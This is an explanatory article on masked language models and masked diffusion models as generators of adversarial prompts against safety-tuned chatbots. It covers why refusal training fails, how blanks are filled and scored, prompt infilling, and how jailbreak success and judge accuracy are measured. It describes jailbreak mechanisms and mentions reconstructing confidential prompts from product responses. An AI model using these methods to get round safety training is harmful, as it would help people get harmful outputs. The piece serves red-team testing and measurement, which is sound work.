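# Masked Language Models as Generators of Adversarial Prompts Against Safety-Tuned Models

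## Masked prediction, safety tuning and adversarial prompts

A masked language model is a neural network that fills in missing words. Its developers hide some of the words in ordinary text and adjust the network until it predicts them well from the words on both sides. The best-known is BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018 as a tool for classifying text and finding answers in it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT instead use models that generate text from left to right, and their developers train them further to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial prompt is an input designed to get past that training. People wrote the early ones by hand, but researchers have since automated the work. Some use masked language models because they can change the wording at a chosen place in a prompt and leave the rest alone.

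### Two ways to predict a word

A language model treats a line of text, such as "The film was so dull that I fell asleep" from a film review, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it. When it predicts the fifth word of this line, it has only "The film was so", and "good", "funny", "long" and "dull" are all reasonable continuations. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. To generate text, the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

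A masked language model predicts a missing token from the words on both sides of it. Given "The film was so ___ that I fell asleep", it assigns every token a probability of filling the blank, and the words after the blank make "funny" very unlikely. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took the idea from the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 as a measure of how readable a text is.

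The words to be predicted must be hidden because, in a network of many layers where every position draws on every other, a visible word would leak into its own prediction through its neighbours and make the task trivial. Autoregressive models avoid this leak by cutting each position off from everything to its right. BERT's training program instead picks 15% of the tokens at random and trains the network to restore them. If it picks "dull", it replaces the word with a special mask token 80% of the time and a random word 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. It uses this mixture because the mask token never occurs in the texts that people later want the model to classify. Since any word might be the wrong one, the network has to keep a usable representation of every position.

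This training is less efficient per page of text, since the network learns from 15% of the tokens and an autoregressive model learns from all of them, but it worked better for reading tasks. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, an autoregressive model, and it averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of reading tests, compared with GPT's 75.1. BERT also had more training text, but after follow-up experiments the researchers attributed most of the gain to the training tasks and the two-sided context.

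### BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT

All three models are encoders, networks that read a whole text at once and represent each token in its context as a list of numbers. A user adds a small output layer and trains the result on labelled examples, for instance of spam or favourable reviews. BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with a side task of telling whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text.

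*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design but changed how it was trained. BERT's original program masked each text in ten fixed ways in advance, so 40 passes through the data repeated each pattern four times. RoBERTa draws a new pattern each time. This change had little effect by itself. New patterns scored 78.7 against 78.3 for fixed ones on a question-answering benchmark, and 84.0 against 84.3 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The other changes mattered more. Trained on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT, but with larger batches and no side task, RoBERTa scored 89.0 on MNLI, compared with 86.6 for the larger version of BERT. Ten times as much text and longer training raised the score to 90.2.

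*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) was designed to save memory. All its layers use the same parameters, so the text passes through one set of weights twelve or more times. Its vocabulary table is also smaller. BERT's smaller version stores 768 numbers for each of 30,000 tokens, about 23 million in total, while ALBERT stores 128 per token plus a small matrix that expands them, about 4 million in total. These changes bring the smallest ALBERT down to 12 million parameters. The largest ALBERT has fewer parameters than the larger BERT, but its layers are so wide that it needs more computation and went through its training data about three times more slowly.

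ALBERT also differs in its masking, which hides runs of one, two or three whole words with probabilities of about 55%, 27% and 18%. Its training therefore covers short phrases as well as single words, which matters for rewriting prompts.

| | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 and 340 million | 124 and 355 million | 12 to 235 million |
| Same parameters in every layer | No | No | Yes |
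| Vocabulary | 30,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
| Training text | 16 GB | 160 GB | 16 GB for the baseline models |
| Masking | Tokens, in patterns fixed beforehand | Tokens, in a new pattern each time | Runs of up to three words |
| Side task | Does the second passage follow the first? | None | Are the two passages in the right order? |

The figure for the smaller RoBERTa comes from *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022), which tests the three families on removing personal details from medical records. Encoders are typically used for tasks like this rather than for writing. Devlin and colleagues note that the field reserves the name "decoder" for the left-to-right design because it can generate text. An encoder has no natural next step, so someone has to specify where the blanks are and how many tokens each should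 hold.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) compared encoders and autoregressive models trained in matched pairs, with the same data and nearly the same recipe. To generate text with an encoder, they appended three mask tokens to the text, filled in the first, and repeated. On MNLI, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, against 88.2 for an autoregressive model with 400 million. The autoregressive models did much better on average on the generative tests, though the encoders won on some that resemble multiple-choice exams. Further training did not close the gap. A 1-billion-parameter encoder given another 50 billion tokens of left-to-right training scored 18.9 on a set of school mathematics problems, against 32.0 for its autoregressive counterpart.

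*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports similar results from 38 models on tasks that require understanding text. Masked training generally produced better representations of text, while left-to-right training learned more from the same amount of data. For a fixed computing budget, left-to-right training followed by masked training worked best. Weller and colleagues suspect that this last result arose because the models were trained on only 100 billion tokens of text.

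Encoders could still write prompts. Changing part of a prompt is infilling, which means filling in blanks in a passage while the other words stay fixed, and this is close to BERT's training task. For long passages, researchers have instead turned to masked diffusion models, which are much larger and restore masked text over many steps.

### How refusals arise, and why they can fail

A pretrained language model continues text with no particular tendency to be useful or polite, and it reproduces the abuse and prejudice in its web data. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual remedies. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on pairs of an instruction and a good response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's preferences between responses,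 train a second model to predict those preferences as a score, and adjust the first model towards responses that score highly. If people prefer refusals to helpful answers when requests are harmful, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

Refusal is therefore a learned behavior. Developers often add separate input and output filters, but whether the model itself refuses a prompt depends on how far that behavior generalizes beyond the training examples.

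*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training may not extend far enough. The first is competing objectives. The same model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other so that refusing becomes the less probable response. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so the model can interpret and answer some requests unlike any in its examples of refusal.

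Wei and colleagues tested the idea by designing new attacks based on it and trying them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests they evaluated, including all 32 in a set adapted from the developers' own safety tests. A reply counted as a success if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate. Both models are long out of date, and the percentages are no guide to current ones. The control experiments provide more durable evidence. When the researchers altered the part of a prompt that they thought made the attack succeed, the restricted behaviour disappeared, as expected if the explanation were right.

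This explanation remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the specific reasons for these failures are not sufficiently understood and treats the two factors as the prominent candidate explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts more emphasis on mismatched generalisation and conjectures that techniques a model resists individually may succeed in combination. The two factors are also hard to separate, since one prompt can involve both.

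Mismatched generalisation is the more relevant of the two for masked language models. A model like BERT replaces words with others that fit, so its output is mostly ordinary English in a new wording. It seems plausible that safety training handles ordinary English better than it handles strange formats, but only tests on particular models can show how much better.

### Prompts, templates and access

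Research on adversarial inputs began with classifiers. A few altered pixels could make an image model label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a few altered words could make a sentiment classifier misclassify a film review. Attacks on safety-tuned models usually have a different aim. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker wants the model to use an ability it has, and that a wrong answer would be useless.

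Many adversarial prompts do not depend on the particular request. A prompt template is reusable wording with a slot in it, such as the harmless "Summarise this review in one sentence: ___". A tester can put hundreds of requests in the slot, so a template that gets past a model's refusals matters more than a single prompt that does. It matters even more if it transfers, meaning it also works on models other than the one the tester developed it on.

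What an attacker can do depends on access to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. For images, that calculation directly yields a slightly altered picture. Text is harder because no token lies halfway between "dull" and "slow", so the calculation can only suggest which whole tokens to try. With black-box access, the attacker sends prompts and reads the answers. Some attackers fall between the two, such as one who has the weights from before the safety training. The US standards institute NIST classifies attackers on the same scale, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*.

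A black-box attacker can work directly on the target model. Wei and colleagues did this through an ordinary chat interface, and most of their attacks did not need adjusting in response to the target's replies. Shayegani and colleagues' description of the black-box attacker as having to build a stand-in for the target, attack that, and hope the attack transfers is therefore too narrow. A masked language model suits direct black-box access because it can propose new wordings without any information from inside the target, and the target's answers are enough to show which wordings worked.

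One more measure comes up constantly in work on these prompts. Perplexity expresses how unexpected a text is to a language model, and for a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. The line about the dull film would have a low perplexity, but putting its words in random order would make it high.

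Perplexity depends on the model that computes it and on the kind of prediction. Liu and colleagues report perplexities between 3.68 and 3.99 for masked tokens, but these aren't comparable with left-to-right figures because the masked model could use the words on both sides of each token. Perplexity also measures only how predictable a text is, so a harmful request in fluent English can score as low as a harmless one.

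### Testing and misuse

Before releasing a model, developers can generate adversarial prompts themselves to measure how often its refusals fail. They usually report this as an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds. Prompts from the internet are poorly suited to this because developers may already have patched the model against them. Shayegani and colleagues report that ChatGPT had stopped giving out private information in response to known jailbreak prompts by March 2023, and conjecture that OpenAI had patched those cases by hand. If so, a test with the same prompts would have shown little more than that the patch worked. New wordings are a better test of whether a fix works beyond the examples it was made for.

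Developers can then use the successful prompts for adversarial training, in which they train the model on each prompt paired with the response they would have preferred. Although each successful prompt proves that a weakness exists, a run of unsuccessful attempts may only mean that the search was poor.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. These models are capable enough to affect public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale.

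A prompt that helps a developer find a weakness can also help an attacker exploit it. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their preliminary results, and their paper described their strongest attacks in general terms without giving the specific prompts. They defended publication by arguing that open discussion of weaknesses helps to fix them. Many jailbreaks were already circulating on social media, so withholding the paper would have offered limited protection. A published generator is harder to defend against than a published prompt, because it can keep producing new prompts after a developer has trained the model to resist the earlier ones.

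Encoders make that problem a little worse. They are small and free to download, and Weller and colleagues count 90 million downloads of the smaller BERT in March 2025. BERT's training tasks also don't teach it to refuse, so someone using it to reword a harmful prompt has no safety training to get past.

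## How a masked model fills several blanks

Rewording a prompt usually means replacing more than one word. Masked language models are better suited to filling one blank than several, because they are trained to predict each missing word separately. The usual remedy is to fill the blanks over several rounds, which masked diffusion models are trained to do.

### The two training losses

Take a text x of L tokens, x₁ to x_L, and write p(a | b) for the probability that a model gives to a when its input is b. An autoregressive model's probability for the whole text is the product of its predictions:

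p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Training minimises −log p(x), which is the sum of the −log of each factor. A token the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one it gave probability 1/2 adds log 2, about 0.69. Any probability distribution over texts factorises in this way, so even a bad autoregressive model's predictions always belong to a single distribution.

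For a masked language model, let M be the set of hidden positions and z the text with those positions masked. The loss is

masked-token loss = −Σ log p(x_i | z), summed over every position i in M

Every prediction in the sum has the same input z. If M includes two neighbouring positions, the model predicts each word without access to the other, so the loss depends on the probability of each word separately, not on the probability of the pair.

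### Why filling blanks independently fails

Suppose the text is "She flew to ___ ___ on Monday", and the only possible answers are "New York" and "Los Angeles", each with probability 1/2. A perfectly trained masked model gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 1/2 each for the first blank, and does the same for "York" and "Angeles" in the second. Drawing the two words independently produces a mixed name, such as "New Angeles", half the time.

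| Name | True probability | Blanks filled independently | One blank after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Los Angeles | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Los York | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

More training can't fix this, because each prediction is already correct. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives a similar example, in which "New York" and "Mexico City" are mixed into "New City". It describes the problem as a limit that even an optimal model can't overcome.

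Choosing the most probable word for each blank separately can still produce words that don't fit together. If "Los Angeles" has probability 0.4 and "New York" and "New Orleans" have 0.3 each, the most probable first word is "New" (0.6) and the most probable second word is "Angeles" (0.4), which gives "New Angeles".

Filling the blanks one at a time does work, because each chosen word is put into the text before the model runs again. Once "New" is in place, "York" has a probability of 1. This method is slower. According to *PIG* (2026), it takes one run of the model per blank, while filling all the blanks at once takes a single run.

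In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) measured how much the independence assumption worsens BERT's predictions. They hid two words in each test sentence and compared BERT's independent predictions with a joint distribution over both words, fitted so that its single-word predictions were as close as possible to BERT's. On sentences from SNLI, an inference dataset, the smaller BERT had a perplexity of 74.68 for adjacent pairs under independence, against 21.59 for the fitted distribution. When the two words were in random positions, the gap was much smaller, at 19.01 against 12.68.

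The larger BERT predicted single words more accurately than the smaller one, but its perplexity for adjacent pairs was worse, at 104.12, when the two words were treated as independent. The fitted distribution is impractical for generating text because it took over 28,000 runs of BERT per example and covers only two blanks.

### Gibbs sampling

Filling blanks in sequence has a weakness of its own, which is that the model picks the first word while the later blanks are still empty and can't go back to it. Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, allows revision. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, applied it to BERT as follows:

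1. Start with a text of a chosen length that consists entirely of masks, or with an existing sentence.
2. Pick a position at random and mask it.
3. Run BERT, draw a word from its prediction for that position and put the word in.
4. Repeat many times.

Wang and Cho generated 1,000 sequences of 40 tokens each from BERT and from the first GPT. They drew only from the 100 most probable words at each step, which gave the most coherent text. Human raters scored 100 samples from each model for fluency on a four-point scale, averaging 2.65 for the smaller BERT, 2.37 for the larger and 2.80 for GPT. BERT's output was far more varied, with an average overlap score of about 10 between its sentences, compared with 40 for GPT's. Someone who wants many different wordings of a prompt might therefore accept slightly less fluent English.

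Gibbs sampling can also get stuck. If the text contains "New York" and the sampler masks "New", the model predicts "New" again because "York" is still there. Since the sampler changes one word at a time, it never reaches "Los Angeles". Wang and Cho recommend running it several times or from different starting sentences.

### Scoring a whole text

Choosing between candidate wordings requires a score for a complete text. A masked language model doesn't provide one directly, so researchers use the pseudo-log-likelihood:

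PLL(x) = Σ log p(x_t | all the other tokens), summed over t = 1 to L

To compute a text's pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, mask the first token, record the log probability the model gives to the right answer, restore the token, repeat this at every other position, and add up the results. A text of L tokens takes L runs of the model. They used the score to choose among 100 candidate transcripts from a speech recogniser. On clean recordings, scoring with the larger RoBERTa cut the share of wrong words from 7.26% to 5.05%, while using the probabilities from a GPT-2 model of similar size cut it to 5.30%. They also defined a pseudo-perplexity, exp(−PLL/L) for a single text, which is comparable only between models with the same vocabulary.

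The pseudo-log-likelihood measures how well the words of a text fit one another, which is useful for ranking sentences but is a weaker guide to how common a text is. It isn't the logarithm of a probability. In the example of the two cities, "New" is certain given "York" and "York" is certain given "New", so both words contribute 0 to the score, as if "New York" had probability 1. "Los Angeles" gets the same score, so the implied probabilities add up to 2.

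### BERT's predictions may not belong to one distribution

Wang and Cho justified their sampler by arguing that BERT is a Markov random field. A Markov random field gives every complete text a score, and these scores determine the probability of each word given the others. Gibbs sampling from such a model eventually produces texts at the frequencies their scores imply.

The argument contained an error, which Cho acknowledged in a blog post, *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak, but it is not an MRF*. The paper gave each position its own term in the score and assumed that changing a word affected only that word's term. But each word is also part of BERT's input for every other position, so changing it alters all the terms. BERT's prediction for a blank is therefore not the one the Markov random field implies, and BERT's predictions may not be consistent with any joint distribution.

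Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings*, give an example of how a masked model's predictions for different tokens can be inconsistent. In a text of two tokens, each either a or b, a model might predict that the first token matches the second with probability 0.99, but that the second is equally likely to be a or b whatever the first one is. No joint distribution allows both predictions, because if the first token depends on the second, the second must also depend on the first.

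Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, use a counting argument to explain why a masked model's predictions can contradict each other. Two tokens with two possible values each can form four texts, whose probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers determine the whole distribution. An autoregressive model gives exactly three, one for the first token and one for the second after each possible first token. A masked model gives four, one for each token given each value of the other, and the fourth need not agree with the rest. With a real vocabulary and longer texts, a masked model gives many more numbers than are needed to determine the distribution.

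Young and colleagues then tested RoBERTa on 7,431 sets of four related word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". In each set they calculated one of RoBERTa's predictions from the other seven and compared it with RoBERTa's actual prediction. The two typically differed by a factor of about 2.2, and the larger RoBERTa was hardly more consistent than the smaller one. They call their way of building the test set "somewhat unprincipled", so the exact factor means little.

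This means that Gibbs sampling with BERT doesn't draw from a distribution that BERT represents. According to Torroba Hennigen and Kim, earlier work showed that the sampler settles into a stable distribution if it picks positions at random, but that distribution needn't match BERT's own predictions.

Goyal and colleagues' repair is to treat each of BERT's words as a proposal that the sampler may reject. They define the score of a text as exp(PLL), or use a variant based on the network's raw outputs, and accept a change with probability

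min(1, (score of new text × probability of proposing the old word) / (score of old text × probability of proposing the new word))

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which guarantees that a long enough run produces texts with frequencies proportional to their scores. In a German-to-English translation test using masked models trained for that task, plain Gibbs sampling scored 9.03 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the new sampler scored 24.74. Restricting both samplers to the most probable words raised the scores to 23.55 and 27.23, but the Gibbs sampler then introduced a new word in only 6% of its steps, down from 36%. Raters scored the coherence of free text from the smaller BERT at 1.23 out of 4 with Gibbs sampling and 2.05 with the better version of the new sampler.

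Even 2.05 is a poor score, though Goyal and colleagues attribute it partly to the lack of surrounding text. Filling a few blanks in a prompt whose other words are fixed should be easier. The method is also slow, because scoring a proposed 40-token text takes about 40 runs of the model, while Gibbs sampling needs one run per change.

### The number of blanks

None of these methods changes the length of the text. In BERT and RoBERTa, each mask stands for exactly one token. If "Chicago" is a single token in the vocabulary, "She flew to ___ ___ on Monday" can be filled with "New York" but not "Chicago", while the same sentence with one blank can be filled with "Chicago" but not "New York". Choosing the number of blanks therefore rules out some answers in advance. In the translation test, Goyal and colleagues used a separate predictor to estimate the translation's length from the German sentence.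 Other masked models, such as Google's T5, avoid the problem because one mask can stand for several tokens.

### Masked diffusion

BERT always trains on texts with about 15% of the tokens selected for prediction, so a text that is mostly blanks is unlike anything in its training. A masked diffusion model trains on every level of masking. For each training text, the program draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. With z again standing for the partly masked text, the loss is

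diffusion loss = −average of [(1/t) × Σ log p(x_i | z)], summed over the hidden positions i

The average is over training texts, masking rates and random choices of tokens to hide. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced the model LLaDA, uses this loss and also divides it by the length of the text. The factor 1/t compensates for the number of blanks. A text of L tokens has about tL of them, so lightly masked texts would otherwise contribute little to the loss. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) points out that the result is a weighted average of BERT-style losses.

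A text of two tokens shows what the averaging achieves. Both tokens are hidden with probability t², and each is hidden alone with probability t(1 − t). Multiplying by 1/t and averaging over t gives

½ × [−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁)] + ½ × [−log p(x₂) − log p(x₁ | x₂)]

where p(x₁) and p(x₂) are the predictions with both tokens hidden. The first bracket is the left-to-right loss and the second is its right-to-left counterpart. For "New York" each bracket equals log 2, which corresponds to the correct probability of 1/2. Independent filling gave 1/4, and the pseudo-log-likelihood behaved as if it were 1. For longer texts the average covers every order in which the model could fill the blanks, and the loss is an upper bound on −log p(x), as *LLaDA-V* (2025), a paper on a version of LLaDA that handles images, states.

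The exact weights seem to matter less than the range of masking rates. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that a model of unlimited capacity would reach the same ideal predictions under any positive weights. In an experiment with 1-billion-parameter models, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that training converged faster without the 1/t weight, although the weighted loss gave slightly better results by the end.

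To generate text, the model starts with nothing but masks and lowers the masking rate in steps. In a step from rate t to a lower rate s, each masked token stays masked with probability s/t and otherwise receives a word, so going from 1 to 0.75 fills about a quarter of the blanks. Words already filled in don't change. At each step, LLaDA provisionally fills all the blanks, then re-masks the words with the lowest probabilities.

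The model still fills blanks independently within a step, so it can produce "New Angeles" again if it fills both blanks in the same step. Filling one token per step avoids this but loses the speed of filling several at once. *DAPD* (2026) proposes a compromise that fills blanks in the same step only if they have no strong direct dependence on one another. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) tests for such dependence during generation, and the number of extra model runs grows only logarithmically with the number of blanks.

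### Filling in ordinary task prompts

A masked diffusion model should be good at completing a half-written prompt because it has been trained to fill blanks anywhere in a text, but its later training works against this. LLaDA's developers masked only the responses when they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, so at this stage it was trained to predict responses from prompts, not prompts from responses.

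Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, tested how this affects prompt writing on harmless tasks. They masked part of a prompt template, supplied up to 16 solved examples with their responses, and had the model fill in the masked part. They tried several candidate prompts on the examples and used the best one for the whole test. Masked diffusion models used in safety tests also infer a prompt from a response, but those models learned prompts and responses together.

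The public versions of LLaDA and Dream, a similar model, did badly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaDA solved 70.8% when given only the question and 73.1% when also given 16 worked examples. When it filled in its own introduction to the question, it solved 69.8% according to the paper's table and 64.8% according to its text. Dream fell from 81.0% with only the question to 54.3% with an introduction it had filled in. In one sample in the paper, LLaDA filled the blanks with end-of-text markers instead of words.

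Fujinuma and Sakaguchi then trained both models further on 95,000 grading examples, in which a model reads an instruction and a response and grades the response. One version was trained with masks only in the responses, another with masks in both prompts and responses, and a third with the second method and then the first. The main tests were SummEval, where the model grades summaries, and BigGen-Bench, which has 2,780 more varied grading tasks. The score is the rank correlation between the model's grades and reference grades, which come from humans on SummEval. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In HoVer, a different task, the model gathers evidence over three rounds of search and then judges whether a claim is true.

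| Further training of LLaDA | SummEval, original template | SummEval, infilled template | BigGen-Bench, infilled template | HoVer, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 0.087 | 0.078 | 43.5% |
| Masks in responses | 0.495 | 0.504 | 0.406 | 50.3% |
| Masks in prompts and responses | 0.481 | 0.465 | 0.548 | 55.0% |
| Prompts and responses, then responses | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.525 | 60.4% |

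Results on BigGen-Bench and HoVer support the claim that masking the prompts restores the ability to fill them in. The SummEval results are less clear because the paper's table and text disagree. In the table, training with masks only in the responses beats training with masks in both prompts and responses, but the scores in the text show the opposite order, with 0.477 for responses only and 0.490 for both. The best infilled prompt scored higher than the original template, 0.535 to 0.507, but only after both stages of training.

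The template is a bigger problem for the interpretation. The versions with masked prompts had practised restoring the same template that these tests used, so part of their success may be memory. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix reproduces the original task description almost word for word, but replaces the descriptions of the five marks with numbers such as 1.2 and 4.8. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi credit these numbers with prompting fractional marks closer to the human ones. On another template for SummEval, written by Anthropic's model Claude, masking prompts and responses raised LLaDA's result with infilling from 0.058 to 0.345, so it learned something more general than one template, but leaving the template unchanged gave 0.404. Dream did better on this template, reaching 0.454 with infilling after both stages, against 0.346 without.

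The infilled prompts also helped models other than the one that wrote them. On GSM8K, prompts from LLaDA with both stages of training averaged 316 tokens and led to 76.4% correct answers, while the 16 worked examples took 3,334 tokens and led to 73.1%. On SummEval, giving the public LLaDA a prompt from the best-trained version raised its score from 0.087 to 0.288, still below the 0.336 it got with the original template.

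Fujinuma and Sakaguchi also used LLaDA to revise short stretches of prompts that an automatic optimiser had already improved. For Prometheus 8x7B, an autoregressive model built for grading, the optimiser had raised the correlation on SummEval from 0.410 to 0.447, and LLaDA's revisions raised it to 0.490. For a smaller Prometheus model, the revisions raised it only from 0.306 to 0.318. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi warn that the same technique could help someone reconstruct a company's confidential prompt from its product's responses.

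## How success is measured

Most studies report the attack success rate per request, so a request tried ten times usually counts as a success if any of the ten responses passes the scoring rule. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this rate alongside efficiency, the share of individual queries that worked. If exactly one try in ten works for every request, the efficiency is 10% and the attack success rate is 100%. A published rate therefore depends on the scoring rule and the number of tries as well as on the attack.

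### Scoring a response

The rule that needs the least compute searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases and also requires the response to have at least ten characters. The rule always gives the same result for the same response. But it counts nonsense and any refusal whose wording isn't on the list as successes, and it misses responses that apologise and then comply.

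Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models with the same 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little text online. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 4 (2.7%) by a graded score, which moved it from first of the eight attacks to last. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

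A second approach is to have a judge model read the request and the response and decide whether the attack succeeded. Some judges are general chatbots with written instructions, and others are models trained for the task. Xu and colleagues trained RoBERTa as a judge, and its labels were 92% accurate, compared with 87.4% for GPT-4's. A judge can recognise an irrelevant answer, but a yes-or-no verdict gives a vague answer the same weight as a complete one. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges also tend to give credit for toxic language that would help nobody. When a judge gives a numerical score, the measured success rate also depends on the cut-off. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes a judge that scores responses from 1 to 10, where only a 10 counts as a success.

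Souly and colleagues proposed a graded score, StrongREJECT, that measures how useful a response would be to the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge model rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and the program rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. A response rated 4 for specific and 3 for convincing gets 0.75 and 0.5, so its score is the average, 0.625. A convincing answer can be false, so fluent instructions that would never work can still score highly. Averages across responses are also ambiguous, because 0.5 could mean that every response was half useful or that half of them were fully useful.

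### Agreement with human raters

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak. They treated the median rating as correct and compared several scoring rules with it. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Scoring rule | Average overstatement | Average size of error | Rank correlation with people's ordering of the jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
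| GPT-4 as judge | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench, a trained yes-or-no judge | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, with written instructions | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The negative correlation means that the jailbreaks that scored best when judged by refusal phrases tended to be the ones people rated worst. StrongREJECT's designers ran this test, but StrongREJECT also did well in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). On 400 human-labelled responses, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each, was the best of the six methods at 92.3%. Its developers also built that set of responses, which may have favoured it, though it came first on a second set as well.

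Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when successes are rare. The second set had 330 responses and no refusals. People had labelled 73 of the responses as successes, so a judge that called everything a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported matched the human labels.

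Human raters also disagree with each other. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), three experts agreed on about 95% of labels for 300 responses. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, matched the experts' majority label 87.7% of the time, and a rule-based check did so 56.0% of the time. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it legitimised harm and 0.63 on whether it enabled harm.

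*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges. Its researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

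The human raters never saw the responses that StrongREJECT had rejected, so their labels don't show that judges get half of all responses wrong. Many of the rejected responses were plain refusals that any judge would label correctly. But a success rate is based on the number of flagged responses, so errors among them matter most. The judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, so a vote among several judges can't replace human labels.

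### How judge errors affect comparisons

Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the judge reports

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two target models that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet it reports success rates of 60% and 46%, because its true and false positive rates are 90% and 30% on the first model and 76% and 16% on the second. Using the same judge for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both.

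If the two error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

A judge's accuracy varies between target models, so estimating it requires human labels for each model. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard agreed with people on 77% of one model's responses and 93% of another's.

A judge's error rate can also differ between kinds of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that prompts with strings of random characters may draw more confused answers, which judges often mistake for successes. A masked language model writes mostly ordinary English, so its prompts might be wrongly counted as successes less often. Testers would have to check the judge separately on the responses to each kind of prompt.

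### Repeated attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

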